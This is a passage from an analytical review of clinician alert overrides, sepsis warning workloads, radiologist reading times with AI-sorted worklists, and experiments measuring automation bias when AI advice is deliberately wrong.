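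The inappropriate overrides are errors, but they are the opposite of automation bias, because the clinicians rejected correct warnings. Clinicians who don't read alerts can make either error, depending on which button they habitually press. At Duke, clinicians accepted about 456,000 inpatient alerts in a median of 2.2 seconds, and cancelled or exited about 407,000 in a median of 2.5 seconds. Accepting often meant only acknowledging a message, so these clicks don't prove that clinicians followed the advice. The similar medians do show that dwell time alone can't distinguish people who dismiss alerts from people who go along with them. If one click accepted a wrong recommendation, the same habit would produce commission errors.

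Researchers often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue without measuring it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for physicians. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate, and only two reported response time. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) was one of the three that reported appropriateness.

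The right remedy depends on why clinicians override alerts. Ray and colleagues argue that if clinicians were so tired of alerts that they had stopped reading them, they would override every type at a similar rate, and the most relevant type would have the most inappropriate overrides. In an earlier study they describe, override rates varied widely by type, and interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Clinicians in that study may have underestimated the danger of interactions, in which case showing severity more clearly could help more than making the alerts more selective. Where fatigue is the problem, cutting low-value alerts makes more sense. *Optimizing Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Using a Multidimensional Approach* (Daniels, Burlison and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to do this at a children's hospital.

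Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, and most logs lack the data it requires. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tracked how 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital responded to 2.7 million fixed-rule drug alerts over 18 months. The alerts appeared as a line of text under the order and did not need closing, so they had no dwell time. The study counted an override whenever the doctor left the order unchanged. Doctors overrode 61.9% of the alerts. The override rate began to rise after about a year, and it rose more among doctors who received more alerts. This pattern fits alert fatigue, but it would also appear if doctors had learned which alerts were wrong, and the study did not assess whether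 overrides were appropriate.

Some hospitals may have little reason to collect the missing information. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events. The clinicians who received the alerts wanted them to improve care.

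### Sepsis warnings from learned scores

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) uses a learned score to warn that a patient may be developing sepsis. Doctors then open a page in the patient's record, where they confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until they know more. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports two years of data from five hospitals. One author is affiliated with Bayesian Health, the system's vendor. TREWS produced 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient encounters, or about 7 per 100. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts. They did so within one hour for 53% of all alerts and within three hours for 73%.

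These times measure the delay before a doctor answered an alert, not how long the doctor spent on it. A doctor who entered an evaluation after 50 minutes might have spent most of that time with other patients, or might have examined this patient and waited for a test result. Henry and colleagues do not report the time spent per evaluation or when clinicians first opened the page, and the published figures for Epic's rival model don't include time per evaluation either. A more recent preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, evaluates Epic's model in live use, but its abstract reports outcomes such as deaths and antibiotic use. The logs therefore can't show whether clinicians review learned sepsis warnings as briefly as they review fixed-rule pop-ups.

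Of the TREWS alerts that clinicians evaluated, 38% ended in confirmed sepsis. Clinicians were not approving alerts automatically, since the figure would then have been 100%. But the clinicians themselves seem to have made the confirmations, so any case in which a doctor wrongly agreed with an alert would count toward the 38%. The study had no assessments made without the alerts that could reveal such errors.

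Henry and colleagues also interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. The clinicians described the system as a second pair of eyes and said they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with it. Many valued being able to check a warning by looking at the patient. At their request, the system waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, so that they had something to verify. They lacked the time to explore advanced features, such as the display showing which measurements had contributed most to the score. One worried that colleagues would "stop assessing" and let a tool tell them what to do. These clinicians were describing their own behaviour, and their accounts may be as unreliable as the pilots' memories of their instruments.

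For Epic's model, the better evidence is the number of patients clinicians would have to evaluate to find one with sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes the same validation study that found a positive predictive value of 12%, or about eight alerted patients per case. The model alerted on nearly one in five patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives two other figures from the study. If the system alerted only once per patient, when the score first passed the threshold, clinicians would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one who eventually developed sepsis. If they re-evaluated patients every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have to evaluate 109. At an assumed two minutes per evaluation, finding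 one case would take 30 minutes with single alerts and more than three and a half hours with repeated ones. Epic disputed the study.

The workload can also change even when users do nothing differently. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*, daily alerts rose by 43% in the three weeks after a hospital's first COVID-19 case, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after staff complained that there were too many. The counts do not show how long clinicians spent on the alerts or how many they dismissed.

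AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* reports that Epic's model produced more than 140,000 alerts at Yale in ten months of 2023, and that staff acknowledged 13% of them. AgileMD sells a competing product. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) also gives the 13% figure for "one major system", but it cites a 2024 paper whose first author, Dana Edelson, co-founded AgileMD, so the two reports are not independent. The 13% can't be compared directly with the 89% for TREWS, because acknowledging an alert and recording a diagnosis are different actions. If a nurse saw a warning and went straight to the bedside without clicking on it, that alert would count among the 87% not acknowledged.

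## Reading times when software has sorted medical images

Hospital imaging systems log how long a radiologist spends reading each case, from opening the images to recording a verdict. This reading time is much closer to review time than how long a pop-up stays open. Several of these logs cover radiologists working through a queue that had been labelled or reordered using a score from a machine-learning model. Most come from chest X-rays and from breast screening, where radiologists look for cancer in the mammograms (breast X-rays) of women without symptoms.

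### How long a reading takes without AI

In BreastScreen Norway, the national screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram independently and without AI. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) uses reading times for 2024 from the programme's database. Each reading was timed from when a radiologist opened a woman's file to when they entered a score. Across 438,484 readings, the median was 25 seconds and the mean was 41 seconds.

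These figures leave out 2,792 readings that lasted more than ten minutes, which the researchers attributed to interruptions or forgotten log-outs. The longest lasted 4 hours and 47 minutes. Including these readings raises the mean to 48 seconds, so they took up about 15% of the logged time despite being only 0.6% of the total. The median is 25 seconds either way.

Radiologists working without AI spend less than half a minute on a typical mammogram, and the programme finds cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women. A median of 25 seconds in a clinic that used AI would therefore not be unusual.

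### The "normal" tag in German breast screening

PRAIM, a study within Germany's screening programme, timed radiologists who could see how software had sorted their cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. As in Norway, two radiologists read each case independently. If either was suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The 119 radiologists could use their existing software or a viewer from Vara, a German company whose staff are among the study's authors.

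Vara's viewer used a learned score to tag the least suspicious cases as "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists saw the tag before opening the images. A separate tab listed only the tagged cases so that radiologists could read them quickly one after another. The score threshold was meant to tag about 60% of cases.

For the most suspicious 1.5% of cases, the viewer had a feature Vara called a safety net. The radiologist first read the case without help. If they judged it unsuspicious, a warning appeared, marking the suspicious area and prompting them to reconsider. The remaining cases had no label. Unlike the warning, the "normal" tag could influence a reading from the start.

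| Cases read in Vara's viewer | Median reading time | Mean reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged "normal" | 16 s | 39 s |
| No label | 30 s | not reported |
| Safety net | 99 s | not reported |
| All cases not tagged "normal" | not reported | 67 s |

For technical reasons, the researchers could not time readings in the control group, so PRAIM can't show that the tag made radiologists faster. The software tags images that look clear, and radiologists read clear images quickly anyway. Half of the Norwegian readings took 25 seconds or less without any software, so 16 seconds may be close to what unaided radiologists spend on the easiest 60% of cases. Similarly, a safety-net case takes longer partly because the radiologist either has found something to describe or has to make a second decision after the warning.

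It is also unclear whether the German radiologists saved time overall. If the timed readings had the same mix of cases as the whole AI group, the mean reading time was about 50 seconds, slightly longer than either Norwegian mean. This comparison is rough because the two countries used different software and timers. With the tag, radiologists may have spent less time on clear images and more on doubtful ones.

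### How radiologists chose their software

Eisemann and colleagues put a case in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists submitted the report through Vara's viewer. They expected the choice of viewer to have little to do with the case. But in feedback sessions they learned that some radiologists read all the cases tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest.

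The radiologists had practical reasons for switching. Suspicious cases often went to a consensus conference, which ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same software. Vara's viewer also lacked some features that help with difficult images, such as enlarging all four views at once, which it gained only during the study.

The AI group contained more easy cases than the control group. The software had scored every case in both groups, and it tagged 59.4% of the AI group as "normal", compared with 53.3% of the control group. Because the AI group had fewer cancers to find, an unadjusted comparison would have understated the benefit of AI. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without.

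The researchers changed their analysis plan to correct for this. They gave the most weight to cases that were about equally likely to be in either group, based on which radiologists had read them and whether the software had tagged them. After this adjustment, the detection rates were 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, a gain of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, so part of the gain may be overdiagnosis.

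The reading times were not adjusted in this way. A radiologist who switched software contributed many timed readings of tagged cases and few of the others, so the medians of 16 and 30 seconds come partly from different people. If the radiologists who liked the quick-reading tab also generally read faster, the gap between the medians overstates the difference between the two kinds of case.

### Did the German radiologists rely too much on the software?

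Radiologists in the AI group did not automatically follow the software's warnings. The software showed 2,233 warnings to radiologists who had just judged a case unsuspicious. They accepted 1,077 (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings pointed to a real cancer.

Over-reliance on the "normal" tag is harder to rule out than over-reliance on the warning, which came after an unaided reading. Eisemann and colleagues say this order limits automation bias. They also suggest that the tag "may exploit automation bias" by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The same influence could make radiologists miss a cancer in a tagged case. The next table compares the outcomes of tagged cases in the two groups. For the control group, radiologists used software that did not show the AI's results.

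| Cases the software tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Biopsies | 82 (0.05%) | 86 (0.08%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (13 per 100,000) | 25 (23 per 100,000) |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among these cases, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. Omission errors would produce this pattern. But the counts are small, and by a simple test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The figures are also unadjusted, and the choice of software could have affected them. For example, if a radiologist opened a tagged case, noticed something odd and switched to better software to examine it, a likely cancer would have moved into the control group.

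The consensus and recall rates also suggest that radiologists were not passing tagged cases without looking. If they had been, they should have sent fewer of them to consensus, but the consensus rate was almost the same with and without AI, and the recall rate was slightly higher with AI. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because for 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer. A case went to a consensus conference if either radiologist found it suspicious, so a careful radiologist could have made up for a hasty one.

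Even if the tag caused all 16 missing cancers, the benefit of the warnings outweighed that loss. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers found after radiologists accepted warnings would otherwise have been missed. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women, or most of the overall gain of 1.0. Patients can therefore benefit overall even if the tag makes radiologists less careful with some cases.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged cases. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among them, but compared with the control group, detection would still have been 16.7% higher and the recall rate 15% lower. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%. The software would then be removing cases instead of only labelling them, so safety would depend on the threshold for removal. Reading time would fall by less than the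 number of readings, because the tagged cases were quick to read. Based on the mean times above, they took up only about 46% of the AI group's reading time.

These counts exclude cancers that nobody found at screening. Some of those appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Eisemann and colleagues left interval cancers to a follow-up after two to three years, which should also show how many of the rejected warnings were correct.

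### Chest X-rays with the AI's results hidden and shown

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) supplies the comparison that PRAIM lacks. This Korean study timed 11 radiologists at one hospital during four months of ordinary work. AI software scored every chest X-ray, but the radiologists could see its results in only two of the months. The analysis covered 18,680 images.

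| What the AI found | Mean time, AI hidden | Mean time, AI shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.1 s | 10.8 s |
| Something | 18.4 s | 18.6 s |
| All images | 14.8 s | 13.3 s |

Radiologists who could see the AI's result spent 2.2 seconds (17%) less on images where it found nothing, but seeing the result made no significant difference when it found something. In the months when the results were hidden, radiologists still spent 5.4 seconds less on images the AI considered clear than on those it considered suspicious. Showing the results widened that gap to 7.8 seconds, so more than two-thirds of it was there already. If the same is true of mammograms, much of the difference between PRAIM's tagged and untagged cases would have existed without the tag.

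The hidden and shown months were not perfectly comparable, because the AI found something in 44.5% of the images radiologists read in the hidden months but only 37.4% of those they read in the shown months. Shin and colleagues suspect that radiologists used the scores in the worklist to pick easier images. Comparing clear images only with each other removes part of this problem, but radiologists may also have picked the easiest of the clear ones.

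The rule for discarding long readings matters more in this study than in the Norwegian one. Shin and colleagues excluded every reading of more than 51 seconds, or 12% of the total. If a radiologist spent a minute checking a doubtful AI finding, that reading was excluded, so the results may leave out some of the extra time that flags cause.

The study also measured speed without checking whether the reports were correct. The 2.2 seconds could have been needless double-checking, or time in which a radiologist would occasionally have noticed something the AI had missed. Telling these apart requires cases where the AI is known to be wrong, such as mammograms that experimenters have given false ratings.

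### Why AI sometimes makes reading slower

An earlier study of the same brand of chest software found the opposite effect. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, compared reading times at three Korean health-screening centres before and after the software arrived. The median rose from 14 seconds in November 2019 to 19 seconds in August 2020. Radiologists took longer over normal images and less time over abnormal ones. (The paper puts both changes at 0.2 seconds, which looks like a misreading of its statistical model. The coefficients make sense only on a logarithmic scale, where they mean about 22% longer for normal images and 15% shorter for abnormal ones.)

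The way the software presented its results probably explains part of the contradiction. At the screening centres, the AI's result appeared as a separate image that radiologists were expected to review before finishing the report, which took time even when there was nothing to see. In the later study by Shin and colleagues, the score was already visible in the worklist, so a radiologist could open an image knowing that the AI had found nothing. Kim and colleagues expected moving the score to the worklist to make reading faster.

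The study by Kim and colleagues also provides the weaker evidence of cause and effect. It had only one radiologist at each centre and compared two months, nine months apart. The COVID-19 pandemic began between those months and may have led radiologists to look at lungs more closely, with or without AI.

The software marked about 620 of the 3,113 images as abnormal, and the radiologists disagreed with more than half of those marks, reporting no lung abnormality on 343 of the images. They disagreed much less often when the software found nothing, reporting an abnormality on 59 of about 2,490 such images. The study had no independent diagnosis for each image, so it can't show how often the radiologists agreed with the software when it had missed an abnormality.

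*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a Singapore experiment that measured both accuracy and reading time. The experiment tested single suggestions, not a sorted queue. Seventeen radiologists read the same 500 mammograms twice, first without AI and then, after a month's break, with an AI risk score and a map of suspicious areas. They were not told that half of the women had cancer. A research assistant timed each case, including the time to fill in a form.

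| Readers | Mean time without AI | Mean time with AI | Cancers detected without AI | Cancers detected with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 consultants | 81.0 s | 70.2 s | 68.5% | 70.5% |
| 4 senior residents | 58.2 s | 50.1 s | 55.4% | 64.1% |
| 9 junior residents | 70.0 s | 50.1 s | 56.9% | 61.6% |

Residents, doctors training as radiologists, became faster and found significantly more cancers. Consultants also found more, but their improvement could be due to chance. None of the groups raised more false alarms, so reading faster doesn't have to reduce accuracy. As in the study by Shin and colleagues, AI saved more time on cases without disease (18 seconds on average) than on cases with cancer (11 seconds).

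Practice could explain some of the improvement in speed, because every radiologist used AI in the second round. Goh and colleagues shuffled the cases and gave the radiologists a pilot session to reduce this effect, but half of the radiologists would have had to start with AI to separate it from the effect of the software. The times are also much longer than in Norway, probably because half of the cases were cancers and each case came with a form. They don't indicate how long a screening radiologist would take.

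### Moving urgent images to the front of the queue

In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a study from Changi General Hospital in Singapore, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists report on 1,054 chest X-rays in the order the images arrived. After a four-week break, the same radiologists reported on the same X-rays again, but this time software had sorted the images into four urgency classes and put the most urgent first. The software also drafted the reports, and the radiologists accepted or rejected each finding.

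The median time to produce a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For images that the software classed as normal, it fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because the two sessions used different logging systems and the first seems to have recorded only whole minutes. The drop is also weak evidence about the effect of ranking, since a radiologist who approves a drafted normal report saves the time it takes to write one. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new order from that of the drafting tool.

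They also measured turnaround time, which here runs from the start of a reporting session to the completion of the report.

| Software's class | Images | Median, arrival order | Median, AI session | Mean, AI session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 563 min | 19 min | 42 min |
| Urgent | 442 | 700 min | 53 min | 79 min |
| Non-urgent | 169 | 684 min | 65 min | 83 min |
| Normal | 415 | 672 min | 64 min | 88 min |

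Most of the improvement can't have come from faster reading. At 2 minutes an image, each radiologist's average of 132 images would take less than four and a half hours. The mean turnaround in the first session was 14.6 hours, so other delays must have added to it. The second session, which assigned images directly to radiologists, probably avoided many of those delays.

Comparing classes within the AI session gives a better idea of the ranking's effect. The mean turnaround for all images in that session was 82 minutes. If the radiologists had worked just as fast in arrival order, each class would have averaged about 82 minutes. On that assumption, ranking cut turnaround by about 41 minutes for each critical image and added about 6 minutes for each normal one. The 6 minutes is probably an underestimate, because critical images took a median of nearly two minutes each to report, and putting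 them first made the images behind them wait longer than they would have in arrival order.

That delay was small because the hospital had enough staff to clear the list. Sridharan and colleagues warn that departments with fewer radiologists might postpone reading normal and non-urgent images, making those patients wait longer. The queueing models described earlier support a similar warning.

The greatest risk is to a patient whose image the software wrongly classes as normal. That image goes to the back of the queue and gets the shortest reading, at a median of 12 seconds. An earlier validation at the same hospital found sensitivities of 82% to 93% across the urgency classes, so the software puts some images in too low a class.

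Sridharan and colleagues point to signs that the radiologists stayed alert. They removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of cases and added one that it had missed in 3.1%. Removing findings protects against commission errors, and the tool required the radiologists to accept or reject every finding. However, it did not prompt them to look for findings the AI had missed, which would help protect against omission errors. The same radiologists had already reported on these images without AI, so comparing each pair of reports could have shown whether findings from the first session disappeared in the second. The study did not assess accuracy this way.

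Reordering and drafting tools don't always save time. Sridharan and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Hwang and colleagues that found no significant difference in efficiency when AI assisted with reading emergency patients' chest X-rays. They also cite a study by Wenderott and colleagues in which prostate scans took longer to process with AI.

### Replacing the second reading

MASAI, the Swedish trial, cut screen-reading workload by 44% by reducing the number of readings. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of cases at each level. Two radiologists read the cases at level 10, and one radiologist read the rest. Before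 each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read, so they could not choose their software case by case as the German radiologists did.

In the trial, radiologists saw the risk score in the worklist before they opened a case, so it could influence their reading from the start. Marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. For the riskiest 1% of cases, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

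Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, or about 1.15 per woman compared with 2.07. The trial did not time the readings, but at the Norwegian mean of 41 seconds, the roughly 48,000 readings saved would have taken about 550 hours. The true saving could be smaller, because the readings saved were second readings of lower-risk cases, which are probably the quickest. A radiologist who knows that nobody else will check a case may also spend longer on it. The saving could be larger if the low score in the worklist led radiologists to spend less time on these cases.

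Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published MASAI's follow-up on interval cancers in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, which met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, with the same rate of false positives.

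Cutting the number of readings by almost half therefore didn't cause more cancers to be missed overall. This is strong evidence that the arrangement works as a whole, but it doesn't rule out automation bias. Radiologists might have missed a few more cancers in low-scored cases while finding many more in high-scored ones, and the totals would still have improved. The trial had no second, unaided reading of the low-scored cases that could have revealed such errors.

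*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI with two trials that used AI differently. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and the pair found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists did. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, one radiologist read each case with AI support and found 13.8% more cancers, but AI could not reduce the number of readings because each case already had only one. The review gives a pooled result for the three trials but advises against using it because they were designed to answer different questions.

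Even a large cut in readings may save radiologists little time. Hovda and colleagues estimated that screen-reading took up 9% of radiologists' working time at Norwegian breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of that, equivalent to about 3.3 full-time positions nationwide. That estimate is based on one minute per reading. At the measured mean of 41 seconds, the saving would be about 2.2 positions.

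Extra recalls could cancel out the saving, because each takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. Hovda and colleagues calculated that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 years of work. In MASAI, the recall rate was 2.1% with AI and 1.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

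## Experiments in which the machine's advice is wrong

Time logs and screening trials seldom show which cases the machine got wrong, so experimenters choose the errors themselves. They collect cases whose right answers they know, attach correct advice to some and wrong advice to others, and ask clinicians to decide each case. Many begin with a run of correct suggestions so that the clinicians trust the system. Some researchers invent the wrong advice, which lets them control how wrong it is. Others use mistakes that a real program made, which are more realistic but may occur mainly in unusual cases.

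Nearly all of these experiments test a suggestion about one case, such as a diagnosis or a dose, rather than a place in a ranked worklist. A radiologist who opens the 400th of 600 ranked images knows that the software scored it below most of the others, but has no specific answer to copy. People might therefore respond less strongly to a low rank than to wrong advice. Or they might spend so little time on a low-ranked case that they never form their own view.

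### Three measures of over-reliance

The size of the effect depends heavily on what researchers compare. In an invented example, radiologists working alone judge 70 of 100 images correctly. With correct advice on every image, they fix 20 of their 30 mistakes and get 90 right. With wrong advice on every image, they give up 14 of their 70 correct answers and get 56 right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
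|---|---|---|
| Gap between correct and wrong advice | 90% − 56% | 34 points |
| Loss compared with unaided reading | 70% − 56% | 14 points |
| Share of correct answers given up | 14 ÷ 70 | 20% |

All three results describe the same radiologists. The gap between correct and wrong advice is the largest because it is the sum of the benefit from correct advice (20 points) and the harm from wrong advice (14 points). Even if wrong advice never led the radiologists to abandon a correct answer, the gap would still be 20 points.

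How much worse people do with wrong advice than when reading unaided isolates the harm the advice causes. The share of correct answers they give up after seeing it shows how persuasive it is to people who would otherwise have been right. To measure that share directly, researchers have to record an answer before showing the advice, and people who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway.

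### Mammograms with wrong ratings

Reviewers can be much less accurate when an AI system's advice is wrong than when it is correct. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that describes breast images and guides what doctors do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

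| Radiologists | Accuracy, correct advice | Accuracy, wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

In the first row, radiologists were right 80% of the time when the advice was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The comparison includes no unaided readings, so it doesn't show how accurate they would have been alone or how far wrong advice lowered that accuracy.

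As a simple, rough model, suppose a radiologist copies the suggestion in a fixed share of cases, f, and otherwise judges as they would alone, with accuracy a. If all the images are equally hard, accuracy is f + (1 − f)a when the advice is correct and (1 − f)a when it is wrong. The difference between the two is f, and dividing the accuracy with wrong advice by 1 − f gives a.

| Radiologists | Share of suggestions copied | Estimated unaided accuracy | Estimated gain from correct advice | Estimated loss from wrong advice |
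|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 60% | 49% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Moderately experienced | 57% | 57% | 24 points | 32 points |
| Very experienced | 37% | 72% | 10 points | 26 points |

In this model, wrong advice hurt the three groups by similar amounts, and the gap narrowed with experience mainly because experienced radiologists gained less from correct advice. The model is crude because people probably copy advice more readily when they are unsure, so the true losses could be smaller or differ more between groups. But it shows that the gap alone doesn't measure how much experience protects a radiologist from wrong advice.

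The setting also limits how far the figures apply to real clinics. Sánchez points out that the AI system was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' ratings had no consequences for patients.

The experiment's high error rate mainly affects overall accuracy. The advice was wrong for 30% of the last 40 mammograms, and at that rate the inexperienced group's figures imply an overall accuracy of about 62%. If the advice were wrong in 1% of cases and the radiologists responded to it in the same way, their overall accuracy would be about 79%. But they might check less after seeing hundreds of correct suggestions than after noticing several mistakes in an hour, so the experiment could have understated the harm that each rare error does in practice.

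The direction of the error also mattered. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more often than either of the other groups.

The radiologists read faster as the session went on, according to a chart caption in the press release. They may have been getting used to the software or checking its advice less. The trend can't distinguish between these explanations because the radiologists had the advice throughout.

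### When the machine errs on easier cases

The gap between correct and wrong advice can also understate the harm. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) studied 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers take X-rays and in some countries also report on them. In an online survey, each participant received three examinations drawn at random from 21 of the arm and hand. They first judged the X-rays without AI feedback. They then saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, and finally the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis with its percentage confidence.

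The experiment used a real AI, which had done well on its test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

| Participants and AI's answer | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after all advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% | +13.0 points |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 points |
| Qualified, AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% | +14.7 points |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 points |

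Before any advice, qualified radiographers were 18 percentage points more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong, which were evidently easier for people, than on those it got right. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy and correct advice raised it. After all the advice, they were right 64.3% of the time when the AI was wrong and 65.2% when it was right. Someone who saw only these final figures, which differ by 0.9 points, might have concluded that the radiographers ignored the AI.

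The falls are uncertain. Rainey and colleagues report a statistically significant change when the AI was right, but none when it was wrong. Only 39 final decisions by qualified radiographers and 53 by students followed wrong advice. Participants also gave their first answers image by image but their final answers for a whole examination, so the two sets don't match exactly. 43% of participants used a mobile phone, which may help explain why unaided accuracy was only about 52%.

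After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds in 32.7% of cases, and qualified radiographers in 19.3%. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they show that the AI influenced students more, but not how often people gave up a correct answer. Trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale in both groups during the survey, so many participants seem to have noticed that something was wrong with it.

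### False alarms on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine doctors in Munich checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. The doctors read the same 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without, and the researchers measured how long they took. Half of the scans contained at least one false alarm, where the software had marked a harmless feature such as a loop in a blood vessel. These false alarms were real mistakes by the software that the researchers had found in a clinic's records.

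The doctors rated each section of artery from "certainly no aneurysm" to "certainly an aneurysm". The table shows how they rated the harmless features the software had marked, and how long they took per scan.

| Three doctors in each group | "Certainly no aneurysm", unaided | "Certainly no aneurysm", with AI | Mean time, unaided | Mean time, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 228.2 s | 164.1 s |
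| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 156.5 s | 126.2 s |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 153.5 s | 117.9 s |

False alarms clearly influenced the inexperienced doctors. Of the 19 features that they had confidently cleared without AI, they rated at least 12 as more suspicious when the software marked them. This is the study's closest measure of the share of correct answers that doctors abandoned, though some doctors only moved to "likely no aneurysm", which is still correct. The doctors also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false alarms, compared with 9 when they read the same scans without AI.

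The very experienced doctors showed no such shift, but they also read 23% faster with AI. The inexperienced doctors, whose judgement changed a lot, cut their reading times by a similar amount, 28%. An auditor with only the time log could not have told which doctors the software had misled. The times are averages over all 20 scans, so they don't show whether doctors hurried past the false alarms in particular.

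Among the nine doctors, those with more experience tended to read faster and more accurately, while those who gave more uncertain ratings tended to be slower and less accurate. Long reading times may therefore have reflected doubt more than care.

The software also helped the inexperienced doctors, who found 69% of the aneurysms unaided and all of them with AI. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, although that fall could be due to chance. With so few scans and only three doctors in each group, the exact figures matter less than the pattern of better detection and more false alarms.

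Two radiologists also told the researchers that they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the software had marked, even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. A doctor who orders a scan for that reason makes a commission error without overestimating the software's output as evidence, so more practice at recognising harmless loops would not prevent the error.

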